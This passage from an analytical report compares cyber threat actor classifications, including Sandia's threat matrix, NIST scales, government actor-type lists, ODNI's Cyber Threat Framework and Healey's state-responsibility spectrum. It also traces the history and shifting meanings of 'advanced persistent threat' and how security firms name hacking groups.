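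Sandia defined a threat as a malevolent actor and left equipment wear and natural disasters to safety engineers. Its matrix covers both physical and computer attacks and has two families of attributes, commitment and resources. Commitment consists of intensity (what the attacker will risk, up to the deaths of its own members or bystanders), stealth, and the time it can spend on preparation. Resources consist of technical personnel, knowledge of computers and of physical systems (which Sandia calls "kinetic" knowledge), and access (the ability to place someone inside a restricted system).

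| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
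| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Level 1 is the strongest, whereas the Defense Science Board's Tier I is the weakest, so "a level one threat" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the scale.

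Duggan and colleagues left money out of the attributes because its value fluctuates and is hard to translate into capability. They treated funding as a "multiplier" that can improve other attributes without changing the level. They also noted that spending can reduce stealth, because an attacker that buys outside help is easier to detect. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, later put a nominal price on each tier.

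The full matrix shows differences that a single rank leaves out. Level 2 outranks Level 3 but has less knowledge of computers, so a company worried only about hacking might have more to fear from Level 3. Level 7 ranks below Level 6 and knows less, but it has more technical staff and more preparation time. The levels therefore follow the researchers' judgment of overall danger, and their order can be wrong for a particular target.

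Only eight of the 3,888 possible combinations of attributes have a row. Duggan and colleagues recommended putting any other attacker in the most similar level, and said they had spaced the levels so that no attacker would be equally similar to two neighbours. This isn't always true. For example, a lone saboteur might have medium intensity and stealth, weeks to months to prepare, and low knowledge and access. This attacker differs by one step from Level 6 in each of two attributes (cyber and kinetic knowledge) and by one step from Level 7 in each of two others (time and personnel).

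The researchers were also inconsistent about whether the attributes are independent. They defined the attributes as having no inherent dependencies, and reported that another Sandia team's work on attack trees (diagrams of the steps an attacker must complete to reach a goal) supported this. But they also wrote that attackers with more technical personnel "will necessarily" have greater intensity, knowledge and access, which Levels 6 and 7 of their scale contradict. They also assumed that very small groups will not have high intensity because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. Their table has no row for a lone fanatic willing to die, who would be an obvious exception.

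Duggan and colleagues tested the matrix on real cases. In spring 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. The researchers placed the attacker in Levels 1 to 3, with high intensity and at least "tens of tens" of technical staff. But they had to assume that one organisation was responsible. Many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, and anonymous posts on Russian-language websites had explained how to join in. The researchers acknowledged that if the attackers were people acting separately, each would need a separate analysis. Many of them might then belong near the bottom of the matrix.

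Another case was Joseph Konopka, who called himself Dr. Chaos and recruited followers through an online chat room. He pleaded guilty to six federal felonies after a sabotage campaign against power and communications equipment caused an estimated $2.5 million to $3 million in damage. Duggan and colleagues rated him Level 6. Such cases show that analysts can assign a level to many attackers. But the researchers inferred the attributes from the attacks that the levels were supposed to explain, so the cases do not show that two analysts would choose the same level or that the level predicts anything.

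### MITRE's Cyber Prep and the question of influence

Cyber Prep comes from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. It pairs levels of adversary with levels of preparedness, so an organisation decides which kind of adversary it has to worry about and then looks up the matching approach to defence. That direct link to defences makes it closer to what a planner needs than NIST's worksheets are. The survey by Bodeau and colleagues groups it with NIST's publications as a framework for managing cyber risk.

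The documents support only parts of a line of descent from Sandia through Cyber Prep to NIST. Sandia's matrix grew out of threat profiles that Duggan had published in 2005. Three MITRE employees, including Deborah Bodeau, belonged to the working group that wrote Revision 1, so MITRE's ideas could easily have reached it. NIST cites neither Cyber Prep nor Sandia in its references, but this is weak evidence against influence because the list contains only laws, policies, standards and official guidelines.

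### What separate scales gain and lose

The clearest advantage of NIST's approach is that it puts accidents and attacks in the same list. Suppose the hearing-aid company keeps its designs on one ageing disk with no backup. The disk is likely to fail less than once a year but more than once in ten years, and NIST rates that likelihood as low. A failure would almost certainly cause harm, so the overall likelihood is moderate. Combined with a high impact, this gives a moderate risk, the same as for the foreign intelligence service. A backup would cost very little compared with defending against spies, but someone choosing a tier of attacker would not think of it.

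The scale for accidents is also better than the one for attacks because it gives frequencies as well as words. "High" means that an accident happens between 10 and 100 times a year, so an assessor can check the rating against the company's records. On the attack scale, "high" means only that the adversary is "highly likely" to start the attack.

Rating intent and targeting separately from capability also helps in assessing attackers. The targeting column shows why the chain of bakeries can mostly ignore a large intelligence service, which a scale of capability alone would rank as its most alarming adversary. Separate ratings also make it easier to record what NIST calls threat shifting, where attackers respond to better defences by waiting, bringing more resources, changing their methods or choosing another target. When an attacker moves on to an easier company, its targeting changes but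 its capability stays the same.

NIST's approach doesn't give a single answer to the question of how strong an attacker an organization must withstand. Instead, a security manager gets a worksheet with a row for each threat event. A supplier cannot easily build a product to meet a worksheet, and two companies cannot easily compare their worksheets, especially if they have altered the scales.

The manager could take the highest capability rating in the worksheet, but for most companies that rating would belong to a state with no interest in them. Leaving out attackers with low targeting ratings would fix that, but it would also remove the criminals who attack anyone with an unpatched server. The manager would have to decide how much interest an attacker at each capability level must have to matter.

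## Government lists of actor types

NIST rates an attacker's motives separately from its type, but most governments publish a short list of actor types, each with a typical motive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) lists six: nation-states with geopolitical aims, cybercriminals who want profit, hacktivists (activists who attack computers for a cause) motivated by ideology, terrorist groups motivated by violent ideology, thrill-seekers who want satisfaction, and discontented insiders.

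Using a list like this requires no technical knowledge. A hospital manager can ask what each type of attacker would want from the hospital. Criminals would want a ransom, a state might want a politician's medical records, and a thrill-seeker might just want to see whether they can break in.

The six types mix at least three criteria. The list defines nation-states by who the attacker works for, cybercriminals by motive, and insiders by access. An engineer who copies an employer's designs for a foreign government in return for money fits all three types.

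### Five official lists

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a similar list in *Federal Cybersecurity Challenges* (2016). Two annual European assessments use fewer groups. One is from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), and the other is *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025* (2025), from the Dutch National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV). A dash in the table means the type is not one of the main groups.

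| Type | GAO | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | ENISA | NCTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Nations that sponsor or sanction attacks | Nation-states | State-aligned groups, sorted by country | State actors |
| Criminals | Criminals and organised crime | Cybercriminals | Cybercriminals | Cybercriminals |
| Activists | Combined with hackers | Hacktivists | Hacktivists | Hacktivists, often state-backed |
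| Thrill-seekers | Combined with hackers | Thrill-seekers | – | – |
| Terrorists | Terrorists | Terrorist groups | – | – |
| Insiders | Malicious insiders | Insiders | – | – |

GAO's "hackers/hacktivists" row covers people whose motives can include challenge, revenge, stalking, money or politics. Someone who breaks into a bank alone to steal money could therefore fit in either that row or the one for criminals. An older GAO table, from 2005, mixed its criteria even more, with separate rows for phishers, spammers and people who run networks of hijacked computers, although a single criminal group might do all three.

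GAO's entry for insiders improved between 2009 and 2016. In testimony from November 2009, GAO named "disgruntled employees", which leaves out an employee who sells customer records but has no grievance. By 2016, it was describing malicious insiders as employees or contractors whose positions give them access.

The fifth list is the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment. On March 18, 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the current edition, which it announced in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented it to the House intelligence committee largely by country. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she named terrorist groups as likely plotters of attacks abroad and said that state actors present a risk "broader in scope" because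 they seek new capabilities in both physical and cyber warfare. Grouping threats by country suits people who make foreign policy, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know which criminals to expect.

Her testimony also included a case that fits poorly in all of these lists. North Korea "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025 and used it to help fund its weapons programmes, according to New Kerala's *US Intel Warns*. GAO says nations attack for espionage or information warfare, and the Canadian list gives profit as criminals' motive. A cryptocurrency exchange that relied on either description might not expect a government to steal from it.

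The lists also disagree about terrorists, probably because they have different purposes. An introduction to the subject is meant to cover everyone who might attack, while an annual assessment concentrates on those who did. In 2017 *A never-ending race*, a report by the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, said that terrorist groups did not yet seem to have the skills for a serious cyber attack, but that it was "only a question of time". Leaving terrorists out is reasonable in a summary of the year's incidents but riskier in a list of whom to prepare for.

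Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, shut down its pipeline as a precaution in 2021 after criminals attacked its computers. MITRE's *Using Intent Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023) considers the same attack by terrorists who wanted to cause panic, and argues that the two kinds of attack may differ by "a few keystrokes, if any at all". If so, much of a defender's preparation for criminals would also work against terrorists.

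Even when lists use the same types, their statistics can give different impressions of which type matters most. Hacktivists accounted for almost 80% of the incidents in ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, mostly by flooding websites with traffic, but only 2% of those incidents disrupted a service. ENISA considered ransomware the threat with the most impact. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's own institutions, attributes 38% of recorded activity to espionage and "prepositioning" (gaining access now for later use) and 30% to cybercrime. The two organisations cover different victims and count different things, and a large number of minor attacks on public websites can dominate a count of incidents while doing very little damage.

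### The Delft study of the Dutch list

The Dutch government had doubts about its own list and commissioned a study of it. For years, its annual assessment had used a typology of actors with different motives, intentions and capabilities. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security Assessment Netherlands 2016* (2016), published the year before the study, named state actors and professional criminals as the largest threats. It also discussed "cybervandals" and "script kiddies", who attack out of mischief or to show off.

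In 2017 de Bruijne, van Eeten and colleagues at Delft University of Technology considered whether the typology needed updating in *Towards a new cyber threat actor typology*. The reasons for doubt were the list's age and its "rather intuitive development process". The development process is the more serious problem, since age alone only means that someone should check the rows again. If experts add rows whenever a new kind of attacker seems important, they have no rule for when to split, merge or delete rows, and no way of showing that the list is wrong.

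The researchers therefore began by setting out the criteria for a good typology and asking how well recent research and security practice supported the existing one. They then looked for a method that met the criteria, and finally asked what typology it would produce. The method was the main product, because the National Cyber Security Centre needed to be able to update its list continuously. They called the new typology "tentative".

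The method combines deductive and inductive approaches. The deductive part starts from existing knowledge about attackers and builds a framework of the ways they can differ. It then defines types as combinations of those differences rather than adopting existing labels. The inductive part looks for types supported by data on incidents.

Theory and incident data can correct each other. A purely deductive framework can generate types of attacker that nobody has encountered. Most of the possible combinations in Sandia's matrix, for instance, have no row. Incident data can show which combinations occur in practice, but only for attackers who leave traces. A successful spy may leave none, in which case theory is the only reason to keep a row for spies.

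A hybrid method still requires someone to judge which differences between attackers matter and how different two groups must be to count as separate types. But it makes those judgements visible, so a critic can dispute a particular step instead of the whole list. The researchers also wrote a short, standalone description of the framework, which would make the exercise easier to repeat.

### The ODNI framework describes actions

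The US intelligence community also has a scheme with no actor types at all. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* describes what an attacker does, in four stages:

| Stage | Examples of what the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Plan the activity, research the victim, develop tools |
| Engagement | Contact the victim, deliver malicious code, exploit a vulnerability |
| Presence | Establish control, hide, spread through the network |
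| Effect or consequence | Extract, alter or destroy data, or deny access to it |

These stages are the top layer of four. Slides from ODNI (2017) divide each stage into objectives, each objective into the actions that serve it, and each action into indicators, which are pieces of technical evidence. An analyst can tag a report at whichever layers suit the audience. A minister might read only that an attack reached "presence", while a technician needs the indicators. The National Security Agency later built a more technical version, NSA (2018), to standardise its descriptions of adversary activity.

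The intrusion at the hearing-aid company fits the framework fairly easily. Building the fake login page was preparation, emailing the clerk was engagement, installing malware was presence, and copying the designs was an effect. These entries did not have to change when investigators traced the intrusion to a foreign intelligence service, whereas under a list of actor types, the attacker's classification changed from industrial spy to state.

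That stability is a major reason the framework describes actions. Jim Richberg, ODNI's national intelligence manager for cyber, told AFCEA, a professional association, that his office had tried to ensure that objective data could populate the model, ideally direct sensor measurements. A sensor can record that someone copied a file, but not that the person was a hacktivist. Two agencies that disagree about who was responsible for an attack can still describe it in the same words and compare it with others.

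The framework is less objective at the start of an attack than in the middle. Planning and tool-building happen on the attacker's own computers, where the victim has no sensors, so analysts usually have to infer them afterwards. The framework also does not help a risk assessor whose organization has not yet been attacked work out who might want to attack it. The hospital manager can get some idea of that from the Canadian list, but not from a sequence of stages.

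### How much of the state is behind an attack

All the lists separate states from other actors, though the Dutch list has recently become less strict about this. A government letter to parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, lists criminal, state and "state-backed" actors, and NCTV describes pro-Russian hacktivists as state-backed "in many cases". ENISA writes of "Russia-nexus intrusion sets", a phrase that links a body of activity to a country without claiming that its government ordered it.

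A more detailed alternative has existed since 2012. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, criticised "attribution fixation", in which analysts believe that they cannot assess who was behind an attack until technical forensics has settled the matter. He proposed judging how much responsibility a state bears, on a spectrum with ten positions:

| Position | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop private attackers |
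| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Wants to stop them but cannot |
| State-ignored | Knows about them and takes no official action |
| State-encouraged | Encourages them as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support |
| State-coordinated | Suggests operational details to them |
| State-ordered | Directs them to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of part of its own cyber forces, which attack |
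| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private attackers together |

Using the spectrum, a government can hold another state responsible for an attack without proving who carried it out. For example, if a country knows that a gang is attacking hospitals from its territory and refuses to act, it is at least ignoring the attack. In a follow-up paper, Healey applied the spectrum to neutrality in cyber conflicts. According to the abstract reproduced by El Derecho del Ciberespacio (2012), he thought severity, obviousness, duration and how easily a country could stop the attack were likely to matter.

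The order of the positions is debatable. A government whose own officers attack without permission ranks above one that orders a gang to attack, although only the second government wanted the attack. The spectrum combines how closely the attackers are tied to the state with how much the state wants them to succeed. The difference between "ignored" and "encouraged" may also depend on conversations that outsiders never hear.

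The spectrum can describe some cases that the lists cannot, such as a breach that affected at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. In March 2017 the US Justice Department announced charges against four men over the breach, two of them officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. Prosecutors alleged that the officers directed and paid the other two, who were criminal hackers, to get into the accounts of journalists, officials and others. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, allegedly also searched Yahoo users' email for credit card and gift card numbers to make money for himself.

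The Canadian list puts the FSB officers under nation-states. Belan is harder to place, because he wanted profit and his clients wanted intelligence. If the hacker's motive decides the category, he is a cybercriminal even when he steals a journalist's email for the FSB. GAO's list puts the same theft under "nations", which it describes as including states that sponsor attacks for espionage. The gift cards don't fit that description and go under criminals, so Belan falls into two of GAO's categories even though he used the same route into the same company for both.

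On Healey's spectrum, the theft of the journalists' email was state-ordered. The gift card fraud was state-ignored if the officers knew about it and did nothing, and state-encouraged if they treated it as part of Belan's reward. The case still needs two entries, but now there is one for each operation, and each records the Russian government's alleged role.

Few people seem to have taken up Healey's terms. TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a blog post recommending them, noted nine months after their publication that nobody seemed to be using them. Yet the problem remains. Brett (2026), in *‘What’s in a Name?’*, found that the categories of actor used by the UK government and media formed a spectrum, and that the line between states and criminals was especially blurred. *Cybercrimebeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), by the Dutch public prosecutors (Openbaar Ministerie), reports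 that criminal groups themselves are mixing with state actors.

This does not mean that states are behind most criminal attacks. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, concluded that a state is likely to have backed an attack only under much narrower conditions than people usually think. His paper is a decade old, and states may use proxies more now, as *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger) observes. But an analyst still needs evidence that a state supported or directed an attack, because attackers who share a government's enemies may simply agree with it.

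### What an actor's type predicts

An actor's type predicts its motive fairly well, but often only because analysts inferred the type from the motive. If they call a group "criminal" because it demanded a ransom, the label adds nothing to what the victim already knew. The label is more informative when analysts identify the group another way, such as from an arrest or infrastructure it used before, because they can then guess its motive before the attack is over.

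An attacker's type is also a reasonable guide to its targets. In ENISA's figures, hacktivists mostly attacked the websites of organisations in EU member states, while state-linked actors spied on public administration. A ministry therefore has reason to expect both. A small manufacturer with no political role has less reason to worry about hacktivists, but it may still have designs that a state or a competitor wants.

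Capability is much harder to predict. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes states as usually the most sophisticated, criminals as moderately so, and hacktivists, terrorists and thrill-seekers as typically the least. This ranking may well be right on average, but capability varies widely within each type. NCTV's *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025* (2025) reports that states are setting up new cyber programmes as well as expanding old ones, sometimes with help from private organisations. The "state" type therefore includes both a new programme with a few dozen staff and an intelligence service with decades of experience, and an established ransomware gang may be more capable than the new programme.

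Criminals can also pay others to do what they cannot do themselves. According to Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information*, almost every step of a cybercrime is available as a service, which opens cybercrime to a wide range of people. The Rathenau Instituut described the same effect among script kiddies, the least skilled attackers, who could take down whole websites by paying someone else to flood them with traffic. This made them more dangerous, although their type and skill had not changed.

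State support can raise a group's capability just as quickly, as the Defense Science Board noted of proxies. An organisation might reasonably give a low priority to hacktivists who have done nothing worse than slow down its website, but their past attacks are no longer a good guide to what they can do once a government starts supplying them with tools and access.

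## What "advanced persistent threat" has meant

"Advanced persistent threat", usually shortened to APT, is a common label for attackers near the top of capability scales. US Air Force officers first used the term to discuss Chinese spies without mentioning China, although it sounds like a description of skill and patience.

### An unclassified name for a classified subject

In the mid-2000s, the US government treated Chinese espionage over computer networks as a sensitive subject, but the Air Force thought its contractors were at risk too. Greg Rattray, then in charge of operations at the Air Force's information warfare centre, says in The CyberWire's podcast episode *Bahamut's hackers-for-hire* (2020) that the Air Force invited the contractors' security and technology chiefs to an unclassified briefing. The chiefs thought they were dealing with one-off hacking incidents, whereas the Air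 Force believed an adversary was running long, focused operations. Rattray says he coined "advanced persistent threat" to explain the difference.

Roberts (2019), an incident responder, says "advanced persistent threat" was a pseudonym for a couple of specific groups in mainland China, probably part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The CyberWire's glossary entry, *APT (noun)*, describes it as the unclassified version of Titan Rain, a code name for Chinese intrusions.

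Accounts differ on when the term was coined. Richard Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer who writes the TaoSecurity blog, for years dated it to 2006, relying on colleagues at defence contractors who had worked with Rattray's team. He corrected this to 2007 in *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat* (2020), after Rattray told him the correct year. IT Business Edge's *The Most Famous Advanced Persistent Threats in History* gives 2005.

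The Air Force origin is fairly well supported. Bejtlich credited the service in January 2010, a decade before Rattray publicly claimed the term, and ASIS's *Countering the Persistent Threat* (2013) reports the same origin, citing Mike Cloppert, an engineer at Lockheed. Rattray's personal role depends more on his memory 13 years later. Roberts had named him in 2019, but only as the person who "supposedly" coined the term, and Bejtlich is Rattray's friend and former student. A dated slide from the briefing would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

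### From the briefing room to the headlines

For a few years the term stayed mostly within the defence industry. In *You Down with APT?*, Bejtlich (2009) searched for it on Google, excluding three companies that used it, and got 34 results.

Then, on January 12, 2010, Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* that an attack originating in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. The attack had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that a primary goal was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, but the attackers apparently got into only two accounts and did not see the contents of any messages. Google called the attack "highly sophisticated and targeted" and did not use the term APT. Threatpost's *It's The Adversaries Who Are Advanced And Persistent* recounts that the security company McAfee did use the term, in the blog post that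 proposed the name Aurora for the attacks. Within days, a similar search by Bejtlich returned 169 results.

Later that month, Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, published *M-Trends* (2010). It defined the APT as a group of "sophisticated, determined and coordinated attackers" who had been compromising American networks for years. Mandiant linked the vast majority of their activity to China but could not tell how involved the Chinese government was. It also found that "the APT" was several groups with different tools. The groups didn't seem to coordinate, and were sometimes on the same computer, probably without knowing about each other.

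Mandiant was much more definite in *APT1* (2013), its report on the most prolific of more than 20 such groups in China. It concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of the PLA, based in Shanghai, and had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. The evidence included 1,905 logins to the group's servers, 97% of them from computers with a Chinese keyboard setting. Mandiant acknowledged one unlikely alternative, that another secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. It attributed Aurora to a different group. Euphemisms for the unit were of little use after Mandiant had published its number and address.

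NIST had meanwhile written a definition that mentions no country. The glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*, from NIST, takes it from SP 800-39, a guide to managing risk. It describes an adversary that:

- has sophisticated expertise and significant resources, which let it create opportunities by several routes, such as computers, physical access and deception
- typically wants footholds in an organisation's systems, in order to steal information or to impede the organisation's work, now or later
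- pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period
- adapts to what defenders do
- is determined to maintain the level of interaction that its objectives require.

The expertise and resources in the definition correspond to "high" on the capability scale in SP 800-30, one level below "very high". The definition doesn't exclude criminal gangs, and by 2013 ASIS was listing organised criminals among APT actors and financial gain among their motives. According to The CyberWire's glossary, some people now apply the term even to hacktivists if they stay in a network long enough. But when NIST announced SP 800-172, a set of stronger protections for sensitive information, it used APT for the skilled teams that nations employ to attack other countries.

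### Four senses of one label

People now use APT in at least four senses, and an attacker can qualify in one but not in another.

As a euphemism, "advanced persistent threat" (APT) refers to particular state actors, originally the Chinese groups that Rattray had in mind. Elderwood, which Roberts lists among them, is an APT in this sense. But it would not count for someone who uses APT only as a prefix in numbered group names, because its name has no number.

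APT can also mean a style of operation in which the attacker picks a target, gets in quietly and stays. The hacking group Bahamut comes close to this. BlackBerry investigated the group and described extensive reconnaissance, patience and a focus on particular targets. It also concluded that Bahamut was probably a band of mercenaries, partly because no single motive seemed to explain its choice of targets. Bahamut therefore doesn't fit the use of APT as a euphemism, even if some of its unknown customers are governments.

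APT, used as a capability rank, means roughly the top of a scale. A gang that finds its own zero-day, empties a bank's accounts and disappears the same night would rank high, but it doesn't operate in the style of an APT.

Finally, APT is a prefix in numbered group names such as APT1. In this sense, any group with the prefix is an APT, regardless of skill. It is doubtful that APT1 qualifies for the capability rank, at least judging by how it got into its victims' networks.

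### How advanced is "advanced"?

APT1 usually got in by spear-phishing. Some of its attachments were programs disguised as PDFs, with 119 spaces in the file name between ".pdf" and the real extension, ".exe". This trick doesn't exploit any software flaw. When one recipient replied that the email might not be legitimate, someone at APT1 wrote back within 20 minutes, "It's legit." The operators were careless about their own security. Schneier points out in *More on Chinese Cyberattacks* that they logged into Facebook from their work computers.

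Carr (2011), in *The APT Logical Fallacy*, objected that spear-phishing is effective but mundane. The usual answer comes from *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (Bejtlich, 2010), which defined "advanced" as the ability to use anything from a public exploit for a well-known flaw to a custom exploit for a new one, depending on the target's defences. Mandiant similarly thought these attackers used the least secure tool that would do the job and upgraded only to avoid detection. The Defense Science Board later said much the same about its higher tiers.

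This answer is reasonable, but it makes "advanced" hard to test. If an advanced attacker can use only simple methods, a phishing email doesn't show whether its sender is advanced. To call a group advanced, analysts need to have seen it do something harder at least once.

"Advanced" covers a range of ability, even among the groups that the APT label was coined for. Some used sophisticated methods. The Aurora attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer. At one defence contractor, Mandiant found three families of backdoor (malware that lets an intruder return) from a single group, each with its own encryption. Mandiant also distinguished between more and less advanced APT groups, and thought the more advanced ones got the most important targets.

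Mandiant reported that antivirus programs detected 24% of the APT malware it had collected. That figure may understate how often antivirus software caught APT malware, because much of the collection came from victims whose defences had already failed, and malware that antivirus software stopped on arrival was less likely to reach Mandiant.

McAfee originally called Shady RAT, a spying campaign, an APT. Eugene Kaspersky, who runs a rival security company, called the malware "a lame piece of homebrew code that could have been written by a beginner", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Dirty, Shady RAT*. McAfee then gave up the word "advanced", and one of its executives proposed "successful persistent threat" instead, saying the campaign "was only as advanced as it needed to be", according to Computerwoche's *Security firms knock heads over Shady RAT hacks*.

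Moran (2011) offered a better defence of "advanced", arguing that the sophistication lay in the attackers' organisation, not their technology. APT1 fits this argument. In January 2011 it broke into at least 17 new victims in ten industries, probably while still stealing from older ones. Mandiant inferred that linguists, malware authors and industry experts must have supported the operators. Although a lone hacker could write the fake PDF, reading the 6.5 terabytes of files that APT1 stole from one organisation in ten months would take a team.

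### Persistence

"Persistent" has two main meanings. Rich (2010), in *Security Strategies for Long-Term, Targeted Threats*, uses it to mean that attackers keep trying until they succeed or the attack is no longer worth it. Mandiant uses it mainly to mean that they stay in the victim's network, as an "occupying force" that can steal more whenever it wants. Bejtlich added that they need not be active all the time, because they are persistent by virtue of having been given a mission. Mandiant found one implant that was set to sleep for more than a year.

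Schneier argues in *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* that against ordinary criminals, a company only has to be more secure than most others, since the criminals will go elsewhere. Being more secure than others doesn't help against an attacker who wants that company in particular, because that attacker will keep trying.

Defenders have to respond differently to a break-in when the attacker stays in the network. In early 2009 a defence contractor learned that more than 100 of its computers might be compromised, and wiped them. Mandiant then found another 20 in two days and traced the original intrusion back to early 2007. Removing infected machines one at a time had warned the intruders, who could switch to machines the contractor didn't know about.

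Most practical advice about APTs depends on the attackers being persistent in one of these senses, and much less of it depends on whether they are advanced. In NIST's terms, the first kind of persistence is closer to targeting than to capability.

Still, the length of a stay depends partly on how well the victim can detect an intruder. APT1 kept its access for 356 days on average and for 1,764 days in the longest case. But most of the victims in Mandiant's 2010 study first heard of their intruders from a third party, usually law enforcement. A less patient intruder might also last a year in a network that nobody is watching. The average also covers only 91 of the 141 victims, because in the other cases the intrusion was still going on or Mandiant could not see when it ended.

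Persistence also doesn't guarantee success. Mandiant claimed in 2010 that the APT "successfully compromises any target it desires", but a company that victims hire after a break-in rarely sees failed attacks. Mandiant did see one in April 2012, when APT1 sent its employees an email that appeared to come from their chief executive, Kevin Mandia, and nobody clicked on the link.

### Who or what?

The early argument about APT was over whether the term names a specific attacker or a kind of attack. Security researcher Dan Geer defined it as a targeted effort to obtain or change information by means that are hard to discover, remove and attribute. In TaoSecurity's *Response to Dan Geer Article on APT* (2010), Bejtlich replied that this definition described the APT's methods, whereas APT is "a proper noun, i.e., a specific party".

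He had already spent much of January defending this view in the comments on his blog. An anonymous reader asked why gangs that steal money didn't count if they met all the other criteria. A Mandiant employee answered that such gangs tend to leave once they have the money. Andrew Jaquith, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, first took APT to be a kind of malware. He admitted the mistake but said others would make it too, and that words such as "industrial theft" and "sabotage" would be more precise. Russ Cooper saw nothing in Bejtlich's definitions that would exclude criminals, and asked why people didn't just say "attacks done by governments".

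Bejtlich was right about the history. If Rattray coined the term as a name for particular Chinese groups, a Russian gang with the same habits was not an APT. But outsiders had difficulty using it as a name because they weren't allowed to know exactly which groups it referred to. They had only the description, and Bejtlich himself explained the term by defining its three words. Anyone who took those definitions at face value would naturally apply them to other attackers.

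The "who" also requires attribution, which many victims never get. A hospital can find out that an intruder has been in its network for eight months and keeps coming back, but it may have to respond without ever learning whether the intruder works for the PLA.

The word "threat" added to the confusion. Bejtlich, like intelligence officers, used it to mean people with organisation, money and motives, but many security companies used it to mean malware. Threatpost's contributors suggested "Advanced Persistent Adversary" to avoid the problem. Carr objected, more pedantically, that an attack that has already happened is no longer a threat.

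### Selling products and excusing failures

Jaquith predicted that customers would soon ask whether their antivirus software had "anti-APT features". Marcus Ranum, another security expert, said the term was marketing for what was really espionage, and that his own company, Tenable, would talk about it because everyone else was. In late January, Securosis' *FireStarter* (2010) acknowledged the hype around APT but insisted that the attacks were real and happening daily.

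Mandiant had a commercial interest too, because its broadest claims about unstoppable attackers were good advertising. In its 2010 report, it wrote that conventional defences don't work and described how its own product had found more than ten compromised computers at a large contractor within 24 hours. This interest doesn't make its findings false, and its later report on APT1 included more than 3,000 technical indicators that defenders could use to check their own networks.

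Victims have a different reason to like the label, which is that it can make a breach seem unavoidable. Moran reported that many people thought it had come to mean any attack that defenders failed to prevent, however simple. Because the label has four senses, a victim can easily give that impression without lying. Suppose the foreign intelligence service that broke into the hearing-aid company belongs to China. The company can truthfully announce that it was the victim of an APT, meaning a Chinese state group. Its customers will probably take this to mean an attacker so capable that nobody could have kept it out, even though the company had failed for four months to install a patch.

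## Names for hacking groups and the problem of matching them

Mandiant used the name APT1 for a single group that its analysts had concluded was behind break-ins at 141 organisations. Other security companies draw such conclusions from their own evidence and choose their own names. One group can therefore have a dozen names, and two names that look equivalent may cover different sets of intrusions.

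### From intrusions to a named group

Many analysts organise their evidence with the Diamond Model, which describes each event in an intrusion by four corners: the adversary, the victim, the infrastructure (such as servers and web addresses) and the capability. Capability here means only the malware and techniques that the adversary used in that event. Analysts look for corners that events share. The responder at the hearing-aid company could fill in the victim, the malware and the address of the fake login page, but not the adversary. The malware linked the intrusion to the two at other manufacturers.

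One shared corner of the Diamond Model can be a coincidence, since unrelated attackers often use the same tools. Recorded Future's *Threat Actor and Malware Taxonomy* requires the security company's analysts to fill in two corners before giving a cluster a temporary label such as TAG-22. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, also builds on the model. It distinguishes activity clusters, temporary groups and formally named actors, and scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility.

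*Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes how FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, named hacking groups. Analysts put directly linked traces into a cluster and gave it a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized". They added traces as they found them and sometimes merged clusters. They "graduated" a cluster to a named group only when they understood how the attackers worked in each phase of an attack and had tied them to a state programme or a criminal operation. State-backed groups got the prefix APT and financially motivated ones got FIN. In 2019, FireEye had 50 such groups and thousands of clusters. Google, which bought Mandiant in 2022, now tracks more than 5,000 clusters, according to Infobae's *Google cambia los nombres de los grupos de hackers para seguir mejor* (2026).

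Five thousand clusters make about 12.5 million pairs, far too many to compare by hand. FireEye's model for finding likely matches treats each cluster as a document with separate topics, such as malware and infrastructure. Within a topic, the weight of a term *t* (for example, one malware family) in a cluster *c* is

*w*(*t*, *c*) = (share of *c*'s entries in the topic that are *t*) × ln(*N* / *n*),

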